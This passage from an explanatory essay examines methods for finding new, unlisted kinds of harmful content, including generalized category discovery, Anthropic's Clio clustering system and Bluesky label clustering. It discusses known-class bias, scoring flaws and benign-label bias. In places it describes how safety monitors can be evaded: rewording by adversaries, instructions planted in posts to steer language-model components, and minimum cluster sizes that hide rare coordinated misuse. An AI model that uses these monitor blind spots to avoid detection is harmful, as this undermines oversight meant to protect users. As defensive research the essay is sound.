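Overall accuracy includes the known intents, which are easier. On BANKING, with about 19 intents known and 58 new, Zou and colleagues report that GLEAN reached 80.9% accuracy on known intents and 74.6% on new ones. The second figure is high enough to show a reviewer that a new group exists. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy for NILC, and most of its lead comes from a strong existing text encoder, which scored 78.5% on BANKING by itself.

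Stronger language models may not raise these scores much. GLEAN did about equally well with GPT-4o-mini and with the larger GPT-4o. For the 300 hardest texts in each dataset, the language model picked another text with the right intent only 42% of the time. Adding worked examples and discarding low-confidence answers raised this to 53%. However, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and the models available in late 2026 are far more capable.

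The number of known categories can matter more. When only 5% of intents were known (about four in BANKING and one in StackOverflow), GLEAN's accuracy fell to 30.9% on BANKING and 22.3% on StackOverflow. NILC reached 59.5% and 76.6% on the same datasets with no labels. The systems use different encoders, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a monitor with few known categories should start from a good general embedding rather than one trained mainly on those categories.

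Newer work continues to reduce its reliance on labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (Gu, Zhou and Xu, 2026) uses a model that processes video, sound and text. The model compares typical examples of each cluster with those of the nearest neighbouring cluster and writes a phrase describing the difference. This could suit harms well, since it is often useful to know how a group of loan advertisements differs from lawful ones.

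### How harms differ from intents

The benchmarks make several assumptions that hold for customer questions but not for a monitor's traffic.

Their categories are similar in size. CLINC has 150 texts for each intent on average, and Wang and colleagues use balanced test sets. Zou and colleagues examined imbalance, but the largest BANKING intent in their analysis has only about five times as many training examples as the smallest. *LUMI* (Lin, Hasibi and Verberne, 2025) tested a label-free method on less balanced data. Its best-performing combination of models reached 87% accuracy on CLINC but 54% and 65% on two imbalanced datasets, even though the evaluation supplied the true number of clusters. These datasets differ in other ways too, so imbalance may explain only part of the drop.

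Intent datasets also have no benign majority. Every text belongs to some intent that the researchers want to find, whereas most of a monitor's traffic is of no interest. A benign majority can make k-means miss a harm even when the harm is easy to separate. Suppose posts are placed on a line, with 10,000 ordinary posts spread evenly between 0 and 2 and 20 illegal loan advertisements all at 11. K-means minimises the total squared distance between posts and their cluster centres. With two clusters, isolating the advertisements gives a total of about 3,330. Splitting the ordinary posts down the middle and adding the advertisements to the nearer half gives about 2,630, so the advertisements end up grouped with ordinary posts. Holding the labelled benign posts together would not prevent this, because the far more numerous unlabelled ones could still split. The operator would need to use many more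 clusters, most of them benign, or filter the traffic first and accept the filter's mistakes.

The benchmarks give each text one label, but the conversations that Mo and colleagues relabelled showed that harms overlap far more than this allows. K-means assigns each post to a single cluster, even if the post combines illegal lending with identity theft. If half of these posts land in the lending cluster and half in the identity theft cluster, both clusters become harder to recognise.

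Finally, nobody in these datasets is trying to avoid detection. A customer with a lost card wants the bank to understand the problem, but an illegal lender whose posts keep disappearing will reword them, copy the style of licensed lenders or hide the offer in an advertisement for a sofa. Systems that pass posts to a language model are also vulnerable to instructions written into the posts. NILC's rewriting step could cause errors even without an adversary. It prompts the model to choose the best existing cluster and rewrite the text as a perfect example of it. If illegal lending has no cluster yet, NILC might give the first loan advertisement the embedding of a typical gambling post.

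Grouping systems can miss fine distinctions even on benchmarks. BANKING has separate categories for automatic and pending top-ups, but Lin and colleagues' system labeled both "card top up issue". A monitor that grouped licensed and illegal lenders as "loan offers" would make the same kind of error, and a reviewer who sampled a few posts might see only those from licensed lenders.

### Tests on harmful content

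No published study appears to have applied generalized category discovery to a harm taxonomy, with some harms labelled, others hidden and benign traffic mixed in. One of the two closest studies, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), clustered posts within each label that the social network Bluesky had already assigned. The share of posts that fitted no cluster varied a lot between labels, which the paper attributes to some labels covering more varied content than others. This approach can find a new subtype of a known harm, but it can't find a harm that the moderation system never labelled, because the data contains only labelled posts.

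The other is Wu and colleagues' study of illicit promotion, in which a language model described posts in its own words. The prompt listed the known categories and let the model name a new one if none fitted, and a second step merged similar names. The new categories included usury, illegal immigration and software piracy. The method does not learn an embedding from the labelled categories, so its success is not evidence that the 2022 method or its successors would work on harms.

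The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take an existing safety dataset, hide the labels of a few categories, and add benign posts until the hidden harms were as rare as they are in practice. They could then run the 2022 method, GLEAN and plain k-means on this dataset, with and without the remaining labels, to see whether labels for known harms help the methods find unknown ones or steer them toward the wrong feature, as the grey cubes did.

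## Clustering real traffic to find unanticipated misuse

AI companies already cluster large samples of real conversations by subject, without the labelled harms that generalized category discovery relies on. People then look through the clusters for anything worrying. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its assistant, Claude.

### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five stages:

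1. A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user is asking for. Each answer is called a facet. The model summarises the request in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other proper nouns.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and ordinary k-means, with no labelled categories, groups the vectors.
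3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from each cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description.
4. The same model builds a hierarchy by proposing broader groups, merging duplicates and assigning each cluster to the best fit. If there are 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, a three-level hierarchy has about 100 in the middle.
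5. Analysts browse the clusters as a tree or a map. They can colour them by language, growth rate or the verdicts of safety classifiers.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the first stage.

Clio needs no harm taxonomy, although its prompts tell the models to describe harmful content specifically. But it can only find misuse that is apparent from the summaries written in its first stage. Suppose an illegal lender asks Claude to write a loan advertisement. The summary might describe the request as an advertisement for short-term loans, which a licensed lender could equally want. If the conversation mentioned keeping borrowers' identity cards and the summary left that out, no later stage can recover it.

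### What the validation tested

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 conversations that Claude wrote on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. It formed the small clusters itself, but the researchers then gave it the 20 subjects, and it only had to assign each cluster to one of them. The 94% therefore measures how well Clio sorts conversations into categories that people have already listed.

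They also had Clio build the whole hierarchy unaided and judged the results by eye. Most of the groups were sensible, but one called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues" contained a good share of the conversations about geopolitics.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second synthetic set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 harmful or inappropriate subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between the subjects.

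Neither set shows how well Clio handles rare harms, because each subject had about 1,000 conversations on average. If a new harm accounted for 20 of the 19,476 conversations, Clio could misplace all of them and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The sets also contain no disguised harms, because Claude wrote every conversation to fit a stated subject. A manual review of real conversations found that about 3% did not clearly belong in their cluster. That rate is good for describing how people use Claude, but the 3% could easily include every conversation involving a new harm.

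### Three uses in safety work

The most convincing finds involve many accounts. In late September 2024, Anthropic identified a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, according to the post that accompanied its *Clio* paper (2024). Asking for keywords on a topic is harmless, and no single conversation broke the rules, but Clio grouped the requests into one large cluster, where investigators saw that many accounts were making nearly the same request. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude.

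Clustering has a real advantage here, because a classifier that judges one conversation at a time would miss the spam network however good it was. Tamkin and colleagues add that several of these operations used formats that would have evaded simple string matching. But Anthropic's rules already prohibited all three activities, so Clio revealed hard-to-see instances of known violations rather than a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

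Anthropic also ran Clio at times when new harms seemed likely, such as October 2024, when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. New capabilities can create new harm categories, as when Meta added code interpreter abuse once chatbots could run code. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped the safety team understand the harms of computer use, but they do not name a new harm. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude selected conversations related to American politics for Clio to cluster. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policy already banned.

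The third use compares clusters with classifier verdicts. For 500,000 conversations, Claude scored how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong:

| Cluster | Claude's score | Classifiers | Likely error |
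|---|---|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit content | High | Often not flagged | Missed harm |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | High | 31% flagged | Missed harm |
| Advice on résumés | Low | Often flagged | False alarm |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | Low | Often flagged | False alarm |

This comparison could in principle expose a missing category, which would appear as a cluster that Claude rates as harmful but the classifiers do not flag. The published examples of missed harm involve sexually explicit content, which was already on the list, so they show poor recall on a known category. The method also treats Claude's score as the correct answer, so it misses any harm that Claude fails to recognise.

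Averaging can also hide a harm. If 5 conversations in a cluster of 100 concern illegal lending and score 5, while the other 95 score 1, the cluster averages 1.2. The paper's chart omits clusters that average below 1.75 for visual clarity, so this cluster would appear only if at least 19 of its 100 conversations scored 5.

### Minimum sizes and rare harms

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. This protects privacy, since a description of three people's conversations might identify them, but it also removes the clusters where a new harm would first appear.

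Suppose a run samples 250,000 conversations and keeps only clusters with at least 50 conversations from at least 20 accounts. Both thresholds are invented for this example.

| Illegal-lending conversations | Accounts | How they cluster | What analysts see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | Together | Nothing (too few conversations) |
| 400 | 5 | Together | Nothing (too few accounts) |
| 120 | 90 | In three clusters of 40 | Nothing (too few conversations in each) |
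| 40 | 30 | With 400 from licensed lenders | A cluster about loan advertisements |
| 120 | 90 | Together | A cluster about illegal lending |

The second row is the most troubling, because five accounts with 400 conversations between them could well be an organised business. Sampling further raises the number of conversations needed to detect a harm. If the run includes one in every 100 conversations, a harm must appear in roughly 5,000 conversations in the full traffic for 50 of them to be in the sample.

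Anthropic avoids part of this problem by switching off both minimums in safety runs. It also skips the automated check that removes clusters containing private information, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The minimums therefore hide rare harms from researchers and the public, but not from the company's safety team.

A safety run can still miss a rare harm, because k-means may merge it with a larger group. In the fourth row, the model that names the cluster reads 50 of its 440 summaries, and four or five of those 50 would come from illegal lenders. The model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so it would probably write something about loan advertisements. More clusters would help separate the illegal lenders but would give analysts more to read. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because knowing it would help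 people work out how much coordinated activity can pass without forming its own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

### How much cluster summaries leak

The case for minimum cluster sizes depends on how much private information would leak without them. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, measured this by planting unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. The conversations formed 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted strings. When the summaries quoted example conversations, those for 50 of the 52 clusters leaked at least one string.

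Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The 22 removed clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a similar share of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore remove two fifths of the subjects while barely reducing the traffic covered, which is bad for anyone looking for rare harms.

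The experiment does not show that the minimum size was necessary. Mehta applied both protections together, and the deletion step was designed to recognise the planted strings, so it might have stopped every leak by itself. The leak rate is also weak evidence about Clio, which writes summaries in new words instead of quoting.

Rewriting does not fully protect privacy either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports recovering medical history from up to 65% of synthetic target chats in tests on a local copy of Clio. It also found that automated privacy auditing missed major leaks. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar pipeline with differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the published output. This limit makes rare harms harder to find, because a few conversations can have only a small effect on what analysts see.

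### Anthropic Insights

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and published results from a pilot with outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR wrote their own questions, and each received cluster descriptions drawn from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse but redacted the ones that explained how users had got around its safeguards.

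In the appendix's guidance on reading clusters, Anthropic also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable", or clustering only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. The second option excludes any harms that the classifier misses.

Cluster names can also make ordinary behaviour sound alarming, such as "uncredentialed legal advice" for legal guidance. Anthropic designed the prompts to encourage this because it would rather see some false alarms than miss real harms. A worrying name is only a reason to look closer, and whether it would make a good category name is a separate question.

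Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If a loan cluster appears in June but was absent in May, illegal lending may have grown, or k-means may have divided the conversations differently. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, so a request for a loan advertisement at the end of a long conversation about website design could easily be missed.

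Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. Privacy testers at Imperial College London could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums will make such links less likely but also make the tool less useful to outsiders who want to find new harms early. Anthropic already merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

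Other companies have published less about comparable systems. Annamalai and colleagues chose Clio for their tests because the documentation of those systems leaves out necessary details, such as the prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Its overview credits the company's Threat Intelligence team and does not mention clustering, so these cases are not evidence that the method works.

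### What one moderation label contains

Clustering can also show what a moderation system has been putting under its existing labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* did this for posts that Bluesky labelled in 2025. It embedded each post's text and images together and used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups posts in dense regions and leaves out isolated ones. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't force every outlier into a cluster, but it may leave out posts that contain a rare harm.

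| Label | Posts clustered | Smallest cluster allowed | Posts in no cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 10,958 | 222 | 20.5% |
| Self-harm | 10,169 | 139 | 35.0% |
| Rude | 214,001 | 2,706 | 49.2% |
| Pornography | 300,000 | 4,815 | 53.0% |

An automatic search chose the minimum cluster sizes that gave the most compact and best-separated clusters. For these four labels, the minimums were between 1% and 2% of the posts, so a new kind of abuse with 2,000 posts under "rude" could not have formed its own cluster, even though no privacy rule was involved.

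The clusters that did form show that moderators apply some labels more broadly than their definitions suggest. Bluesky defines "intolerant" as discrimination against protected groups, but several clusters under that label consisted of insults aimed at Donald Trump and his supporters. Images of self-inflicted wounds appeared under both "self-harm" and "graphic media". One self-harm cluster contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had posted to protest the erasure of slavery's history. Bluesky applies that label mostly by automatic image recognition, which presumably detected the scars. Looking at the cluster makes it obvious that the label covers political protest, which a reviewer would have no reason to suspect from the label alone.

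Bluesky may label only a minority of harmful posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them. All 6 carried labels that Bluesky applies automatically. The other labels, which include "rude", "threat" and "intolerant", depend mainly on human moderators, and Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that fit them.

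## The pull toward known categories

When the marketplace monitor labels an illegal loan advertisement "gambling", it shows known-class bias, the tendency of a trained model to assign members of new categories to known ones. Wen, Zhao and Qi (2022), in *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery*, sort the mistakes in category discovery into four kinds. On the marketplace they would look like this:

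| | Predicted as known | Predicted as new |
|---|---|---|
| Truly known | A gambling post labelled "drugs" | A gambling post placed in a new group |
| Truly new | A loan advertisement labelled "gambling" | A loan advertisement grouped with fake investment schemes |

The bottom-left mistake, called "False Old", is the main symptom of the bias. It is worse for discovery than the mistake to its right, because a reviewer looking through the new groups may still find a loan advertisement that was put in the wrong new group.

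### Why known categories attract new items

A classifier might have one output for each of the four known categories and a spare output for a new one. Thousands of correctly labelled posts train the gambling output. The spare output has no labelled posts, so the model has to generate training targets for it, called pseudo-labels, from its own current predictions.

SimGCD, the method that Wen and colleagues propose, takes the model's prediction for one version of an item, makes it more confident, and uses it as the pseudo-label for another version. Suppose a loan advertisement has a similarity of 0.40 to the gambling output and 0.35 to the spare output, with the others too low to matter. At the model's normal temperature of 0.1, it predicts gambling with a probability of 62%. The pseudo-label uses a lower temperature of 0.04, which raises this to 78%. Training then moves the prediction from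 62% towards 78%, so a slight initial preference for gambling becomes a confident prediction. *ProtoGCD* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this confirmation bias. SimGCD reduces it by starting the pseudo-label temperature at 0.07, which would lower the target in this example to 67%.

Earlier researchers had suspected that the problem came from the classifier itself, or from training it together with the embedding. Wen and colleagues tested whether the pseudo-labels were the cause instead. Joint training helped when they gave the same kind of classifier the true labels of all the images, but it sharply lowered accuracy on known categories when they used the poor pseudo-labels of an earlier method.

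The training batches add to the imbalance. According to *Sparsity Hurts* (2026), most methods fill each batch with equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled items. If the marketplace has 10,000 labelled posts and 1,000,000 unlabelled ones, the model trains on each labelled post about 100 times as often as on each unlabelled one. It therefore learns the known categories before it has had much chance to form new ones.

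### The bias in 2022

Vaze and colleagues measured the problem when they introduced generalized category discovery. They adapted two methods, RankStats and UNO, to a pool that mixed known and new categories. The figures below are for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs split here into 80 known and 20 new categories.

| Method | Accuracy, known | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|
| Plain k-means, no labels | 52.2% | 50.8% |
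| RankStats, adapted | 77.6% | 19.3% |
| UNO, adapted | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| Their clustering method | 76.2% | 66.5% |

Without labels (the first row), accuracy was almost the same for both groups, so the new categories were not much harder in themselves. Compared with that control, RankStats gained 25 points on known categories and lost more than 30 on new ones. In the earlier test, where every unlabelled image belonged to a new category, it had grouped about 75% of them correctly. The two tests used different underlying models, but much of the difference probably comes from letting the method put images from new categories into known ones.

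The clustering method has no classifier outputs that could favour known categories, which explains part of its advantage. But training on labels can also distort the embedding. When Vaze and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding with the supervised loss alone and then ran plain k-means, accuracy rose to 72.2% on known categories and fell to 35.0% on new ones. Adding the unsupervised loss raised accuracy on new categories to 56.6%. A monitor that clusters embeddings from its own safety classifier could therefore be biased toward known categories even if it doesn't use the classifier's predictions.

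### How scoring can hide the bias

These accuracies depend on how researchers match the model's groups to the true categories. A group called "new 3" has no meaning in advance, so someone has to decide which category it stands for. The usual solution is Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one assignment with the most correct items:

accuracy = max_p (1/M) Σ_i 1[y_i = p(ŷ_i)]

Here y_i is the true category of item i, ŷ_i is the group the model gave it, p is an assignment of groups to categories, and M is the number of items. Suppose four items have true categories 1, 1, 2, 2 and a model puts them in groups 2, 2, 1, 1. Matching group 2 to category 1 and group 1 to category 2 gives an accuracy of 100%. This is fair for clustering, where the group numbers are arbitrary.

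It is not fair for a classifier whose known outputs already have meanings. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, give an example with one known and one new category. With gambling as the known category and illegal lending as the new one, the counts are:

| True category | Output "gambling" | Output "new 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 7 | 44 |
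| Illegal lending | 46 | 5 |

If the two labels keep their intended meanings, 7 + 5 = 12 outputs are correct. Swapping the labels makes 46 + 44 = 90 correct, so Hungarian matching swaps them. The 46 loan advertisements that the model called gambling then count as successful discoveries. On the marketplace, those advertisements would still be labelled "gambling", and nobody would see a new category.

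Wang and colleagues call this semantic mismapping and derive when it happens. Matching favors a swap when the outputs involved are correct on more items in total under their new meanings than under their original ones. Here the original meanings give 7 + 5 = 12 correct items and the swapped meanings give 46 + 44 = 90, a gain of 78. The same rule applies when three or more outputs exchange meanings in a cycle.

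The proposed correction, Semantics-Preserving Evaluation, keeps the meaning of every known output and applies Hungarian matching only among the new ones. Placing an item from a known category in a new one, or the reverse, counts as an error. Clustering methods have no fixed outputs, so the evaluation first uses the labelled items to determine which cluster represents each known category.

They rescored seven combinations of method and pretrained model. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, which contain easily distinguished everyday categories, the correction changed nothing. On Herbarium 19, a collection of plant specimens with 683 species, it lowered accuracy on new species by between 17.40 and 25.63 points. The largest drop was for a version of SimGCD built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text:

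| Scoring | Known species | New species | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.39% | 38.26% | 26 points |
| Corrected | 77.34% | 12.63% | 65 points |

Standard scoring had reassigned 119 of the 341 known outputs to new species. This hid most of the bias by overstating accuracy on new species and understating it on known ones. In the ranking on new species, the correction also moved this version of SimGCD from second place to last and Ma and colleagues' ProtoGCD from sixth to first.

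Vaze and colleagues had already fixed a different flaw in 2022. Earlier researchers matched known and new items separately, so the same group could count as a known category in one calculation and a new category in the other. Matching all items together prevents this but still allows the swap. Wang and colleagues cite a later observation that standard matching can give a model some accuracy on new categories even when it never uses a new output.

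### Current figures

The next table uses the corrected scoring. GET is a newer method, from 2025, that also uses CLIP's knowledge of language. The SimGCD in this table is the original version, which uses a model pretrained only on images.

| Images | SimGCD, known | SimGCD, new | GET, known | GET, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 81.7% | 74.0% | 85.7% | 71.1% |
| Birds | 65.0% | 58.4% | 76.9% | 74.7% |
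| Cars | 74.1% | 42.7% | 92.3% | 70.8% |
| Plant specimens | 67.1% | 17.7% | 78.5% | 17.1% |

The large gap between known and new categories on CIFAR-100 in 2022 has gone. LegoGCD (2024) scored higher on new categories (86.0%) than on known ones (81.7%). *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.5% on known categories and 77.3% on new ones under standard scoring. Plants remain very difficult because their species look alike and differ widely in how many specimens they have. Both are probably true of harms as well.

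A gap in accuracy doesn't measure the bias exactly, because new items can also end up in the wrong new group. *MedXplore* (2026) separates the two mistakes for SimGCD on Kvasir, a set of medical images in which some new categories are almost indistinguishable from known ones. Of all images, 14.50% were from new categories and put into known ones, 3.65% were from new categories and put into the wrong new one, and only 2.02% were from known categories and put into new ones. The paper's own method, which focuses on small regions of the image that show disease, reduced the 14.50% to 0.80%. So the bias can be severe when categories look alike overall, but still fixable if a detail separates them.

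An, Lin and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for text in *Unleashing the Potential of Model Bias for Generalized Category Discovery*. They hid a quarter of the intents in three datasets and labelled 10% of the data.

| Method | BANKING, known | BANKING, new | CLINC, known | CLINC, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 clustering method, adapted to text | 75.2% | 44.3% | 89.6% | 48.7% |
| An and colleagues' method | 82.2% | 61.1% | 94.1% | 82.0% |
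| GPT-4 | 80.1% | 15.7% | 90.8% | 15.4% |

GPT-4 had the widest gap of the three, although it had not been fine-tuned on the known intents. The model dates from 2023 and today's models are far stronger, but a list of known labels in a prompt can still narrow what a language model proposes. All these text results use standard scoring, so the true gaps may be wider.

### What the remedies cost

SimGCD's main remedy is entropy regularisation. Its loss on unlabelled items is

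L = (average error against the pseudo-labels) − ε · H(p̄), where H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

The vector p̄ is the model's average prediction over a batch, and ε sets the strength of the second term. Entropy H is highest when the average is spread equally over all categories. If a classifier with five outputs uses four of them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time and never uses the fifth, H is 1.28. If it used all five equally, H would be 1.61, so the loss rewards the model for starting to use the empty output.

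Wen and colleagues found that this reduced two kinds of mistake: labelling examples of known categories as new, and examples of new categories as known. Too much of it made new categories harder to recognise when the number of outputs was already correct. They also found that during training, accuracy on known categories peaked early, then slowly fell as accuracy on new ones rose.

The larger problem for a monitor is that harms are rare. SimGCD trains on batches of 128 items. If one post in 1,000 is an illegal loan advertisement, 88% of batches of 128 unlabelled posts contain none. The entropy term still rewards the model for using the spare output in those batches, where almost every post is benign, so the output could easily end up representing a harmless topic such as bicycles.

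Wang and colleagues' remedy targets the boundary directly. They add up the probabilities that the model gives to all known outputs and to all new ones, average both sums over a batch, and compare them with the estimated shares of known and new items in the pool:

L = −p_known log q̄_known − p_new log q̄_new

Here p is the estimated share and q̄ is the average prediction. The loss is lowest when they match. It doesn't require the categories to be equal in size, so it suits harms better than the entropy term does, but someone has to supply the shares.

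About 35% of the unlabelled plant specimen images belonged to known species. Wang and colleagues tried several assumptions about how much of the known data had been labelled, and each implies a value for this percentage. The results below are for SimGCD with CLIP under corrected scoring, trained with a second loss that keeps the new outputs distinct from one another.

| Assumed share of known species | Accuracy, known | Accuracy, new |
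|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 77% | 13% |
| 63% (estimated automatically) | 71% | 33% |
| 53% | 68% | 41% |
| 35% (true share) | 58% | 44% |
| 15% | 38% | 45% |

Balancing with the true share of known items more than tripled accuracy on new species but lowered accuracy on known species by 19 points. When the assumed share was too low, the last step in that direction lowered accuracy on known species by another 20 points and raised it on new species by only two. Even a poor estimate of the share was much better than no balancing.

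A monitor would probably estimate the share of new-category items less accurately. The automatic method assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the known items, but safety datasets usually come from a different source than the traffic. Small errors also matter more when new harms are rare. Suppose 1,000 posts in a pool of 1,000,000 belong to new categories, and the operator estimates 1% instead of 0.1%. The loss then pushes the model to assign the equivalent of 10,000 posts to new outputs, and at least 9,000 of those must come from known categories, mostly benign.

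Other researchers change the structure of the classifier. Wang and colleagues cite two methods from 2025 that add an auxiliary debiased classifier to counteract the main one's bias. The extra classifier must also be trained without labels for the new categories, and one of the two papers warns that the opposite bias, overconfidence in new categories, lowers accuracy on known ones. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) trains half of a network's specialised components, or experts, for known categories and the other half for new ones. This guarantees that new categories get some training of their own, but if the model mistakes a loan advertisement for gambling, it will tend to send the advertisement to the wrong half.

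Ma and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the separate outputs and training objectives of earlier methods, so ProtoGCD uses one set of each for all categories. It gives firm pseudo-labels only to the items it is most confident about and tentative ones to the rest, and increases the firm share as training proceeds. In Wang and colleagues' tests on aircraft, ProtoGCD scored 54.4% on new models, against 49.7% for SimGCD, but 46.0% on known ones, against 60.1%. Few operators of a safety classifier would accept losing 14 points on known categories to gain five on new ones.

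### Using the bias as a signal

An and colleagues take a different approach. They first train a classifier on the known categories only and freeze it. Because this classifier has no other outputs, its logits show how strongly each known category attracts a text. They then use those logits to correct the pseudo-labels of a second model, which has outputs for new categories too:

- for known categories: corrected logits = L − α · B
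- for new categories: corrected logits = L + α · Tᵀ B

L holds the second model's logits and B the frozen model's. T contains the similarity of each known category to each new one, with each known category's row scaled to sum to 1. For example, if the frozen model classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog, the correction lowers the "dog" logit and raises the "cat" logit more than the "duck" logit. The bias therefore also helps to separate new categories from one another.

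The weight α differs for each text:

α = β · sigmoid(E − E_max)

E is the entropy of the frozen model's prediction, E_max is the highest entropy in the batch, and β is a constant. The frozen model is usually confident about texts from known categories, so they have low entropy and receive a small correction.

The loan advertisement has frozen logits of 4 for gambling, 1 for benign, 0.5 for drugs and 0 for weapons. Its entropy is 0.39, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four categories. With β = 0.42, the value An and colleagues used for CLINC, α is about 0.11. If the second model's logits are 3.0 for gambling and 2.2 for its only new output, the corrected logits are about 2.5 and 2.8, so the prediction changes from gambling to the new category.

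On HWU64, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, the correction raised accuracy on new intents from 72.9% to 77.7% and slightly improved accuracy on known ones. Without the entropy weights, accuracy on known intents was 76.9%, five points lower than with the full method, and accuracy on new ones barely improved further.

The weighting would protect known categories less well on the marketplace, which has only four. If a batch contains a post with the highest possible entropy, a post that the frozen model classifies with complete confidence still receives 2 / (M + 1) of the largest weight, where M is the number of known categories. That is about 3% with the 58 known intents in BANKING but 40% with four categories. The weighting also corrects confident mistakes too little. The frozen model assigns the loan advertisement a 91% probability of being gambling, so the advertisement gets only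 about half of the largest correction, and a post misclassified with more confidence gets even less.

Choosing the constant β is another practical problem. An and colleagues set it to 0.03 for BANKING, 0.05 for HWU64 and 0.42 for CLINC, a fourteenfold range. An operator has no labelled examples of a missing category to guide the choice.

### When the known category is benign

None of the datasets in these experiments has a benign category. When a model misidentifies a bird, it hardly matters which wrong species it picks. But a monitor that labels harmful content as benign lets it through, which is much worse than assigning it to the wrong harm category.

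Suppose two monitors each receive 1,000 illegal loan advertisements. Both block posts they label as gambling and hold for review any posts they place in new groups.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in a new group | 200 | 200 |
| Labelled "gambling" | 700 | 100 |
| Labelled "benign" | 100 | 700 |
| Accuracy on the new category | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |

The usual measures of category discovery would rate the two monitors equally, even with the corrected scoring. Anyone who tests such a method on harms should therefore report separately how many new items the method labels benign and how many it puts in other known categories.

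Classifiers are strongly biased toward the benign label, partly because benign posts are so common in training data. Suppose the wording of a loan advertisement is 20 times as common in gambling posts as in benign ones. If 98% of the training posts are benign and 0.5% are about gambling, benign posts outnumber gambling posts by 196 to 1. A classifier that has learned these proportions will still rate the advertisement about ten times as likely to be benign as gambling. If the training data had equal numbers of both, it would rate gambling 20 times as likely. The mix of training data can therefore determine whether a classifier gives a new harm the wrong harm label or misses it by labeling it benign.

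The breadth of the benign category also matters, because it already includes advertisements from licensed lenders. In monitors that output "safe" whenever no harm score passes its threshold, an unfamiliar harm counts as safe because it doesn't resemble a listed one, even if it doesn't resemble ordinary content either.

Monitors don't always err toward the benign label, though. Llama Guard 2 raised false alarms on code interpreter requests, so an operator would have to measure each monitor's tendency.

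A mistaken "gambling" verdict still causes problems. The operator might only hide gambling advertisements from minors, leaving most borrowers exposed, or report the lender to a gambling regulator with no power over loans. Blocking may also lead the lender to imitate a bank, making the classifier more likely to label its later posts benign. But if the operator blocks gambling posts, the mistake at least protects borrowers for a while and leaves a record in a fairly small set of posts.

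The chance of discovery depends heavily on how many posts share the label that reviewers sample from. Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 posts contains 100 illegal loan advertisements, and reviewers check a random sample of the posts under one label.

| Where all 100 advertisements are | Posts with that label | Share that are illegal loans | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
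| Gambling | 5,000 | 2% | About 150 |
| Benign | 990,000 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Reviewers may also look at gambling posts for other reasons, such as an appeal from a lender whose loan advertisement was wrongly labelled as gambling. The lender would not appeal if the advertisement were labelled "safe". A borrower might report it, but only after seeing it and recognising the problem.

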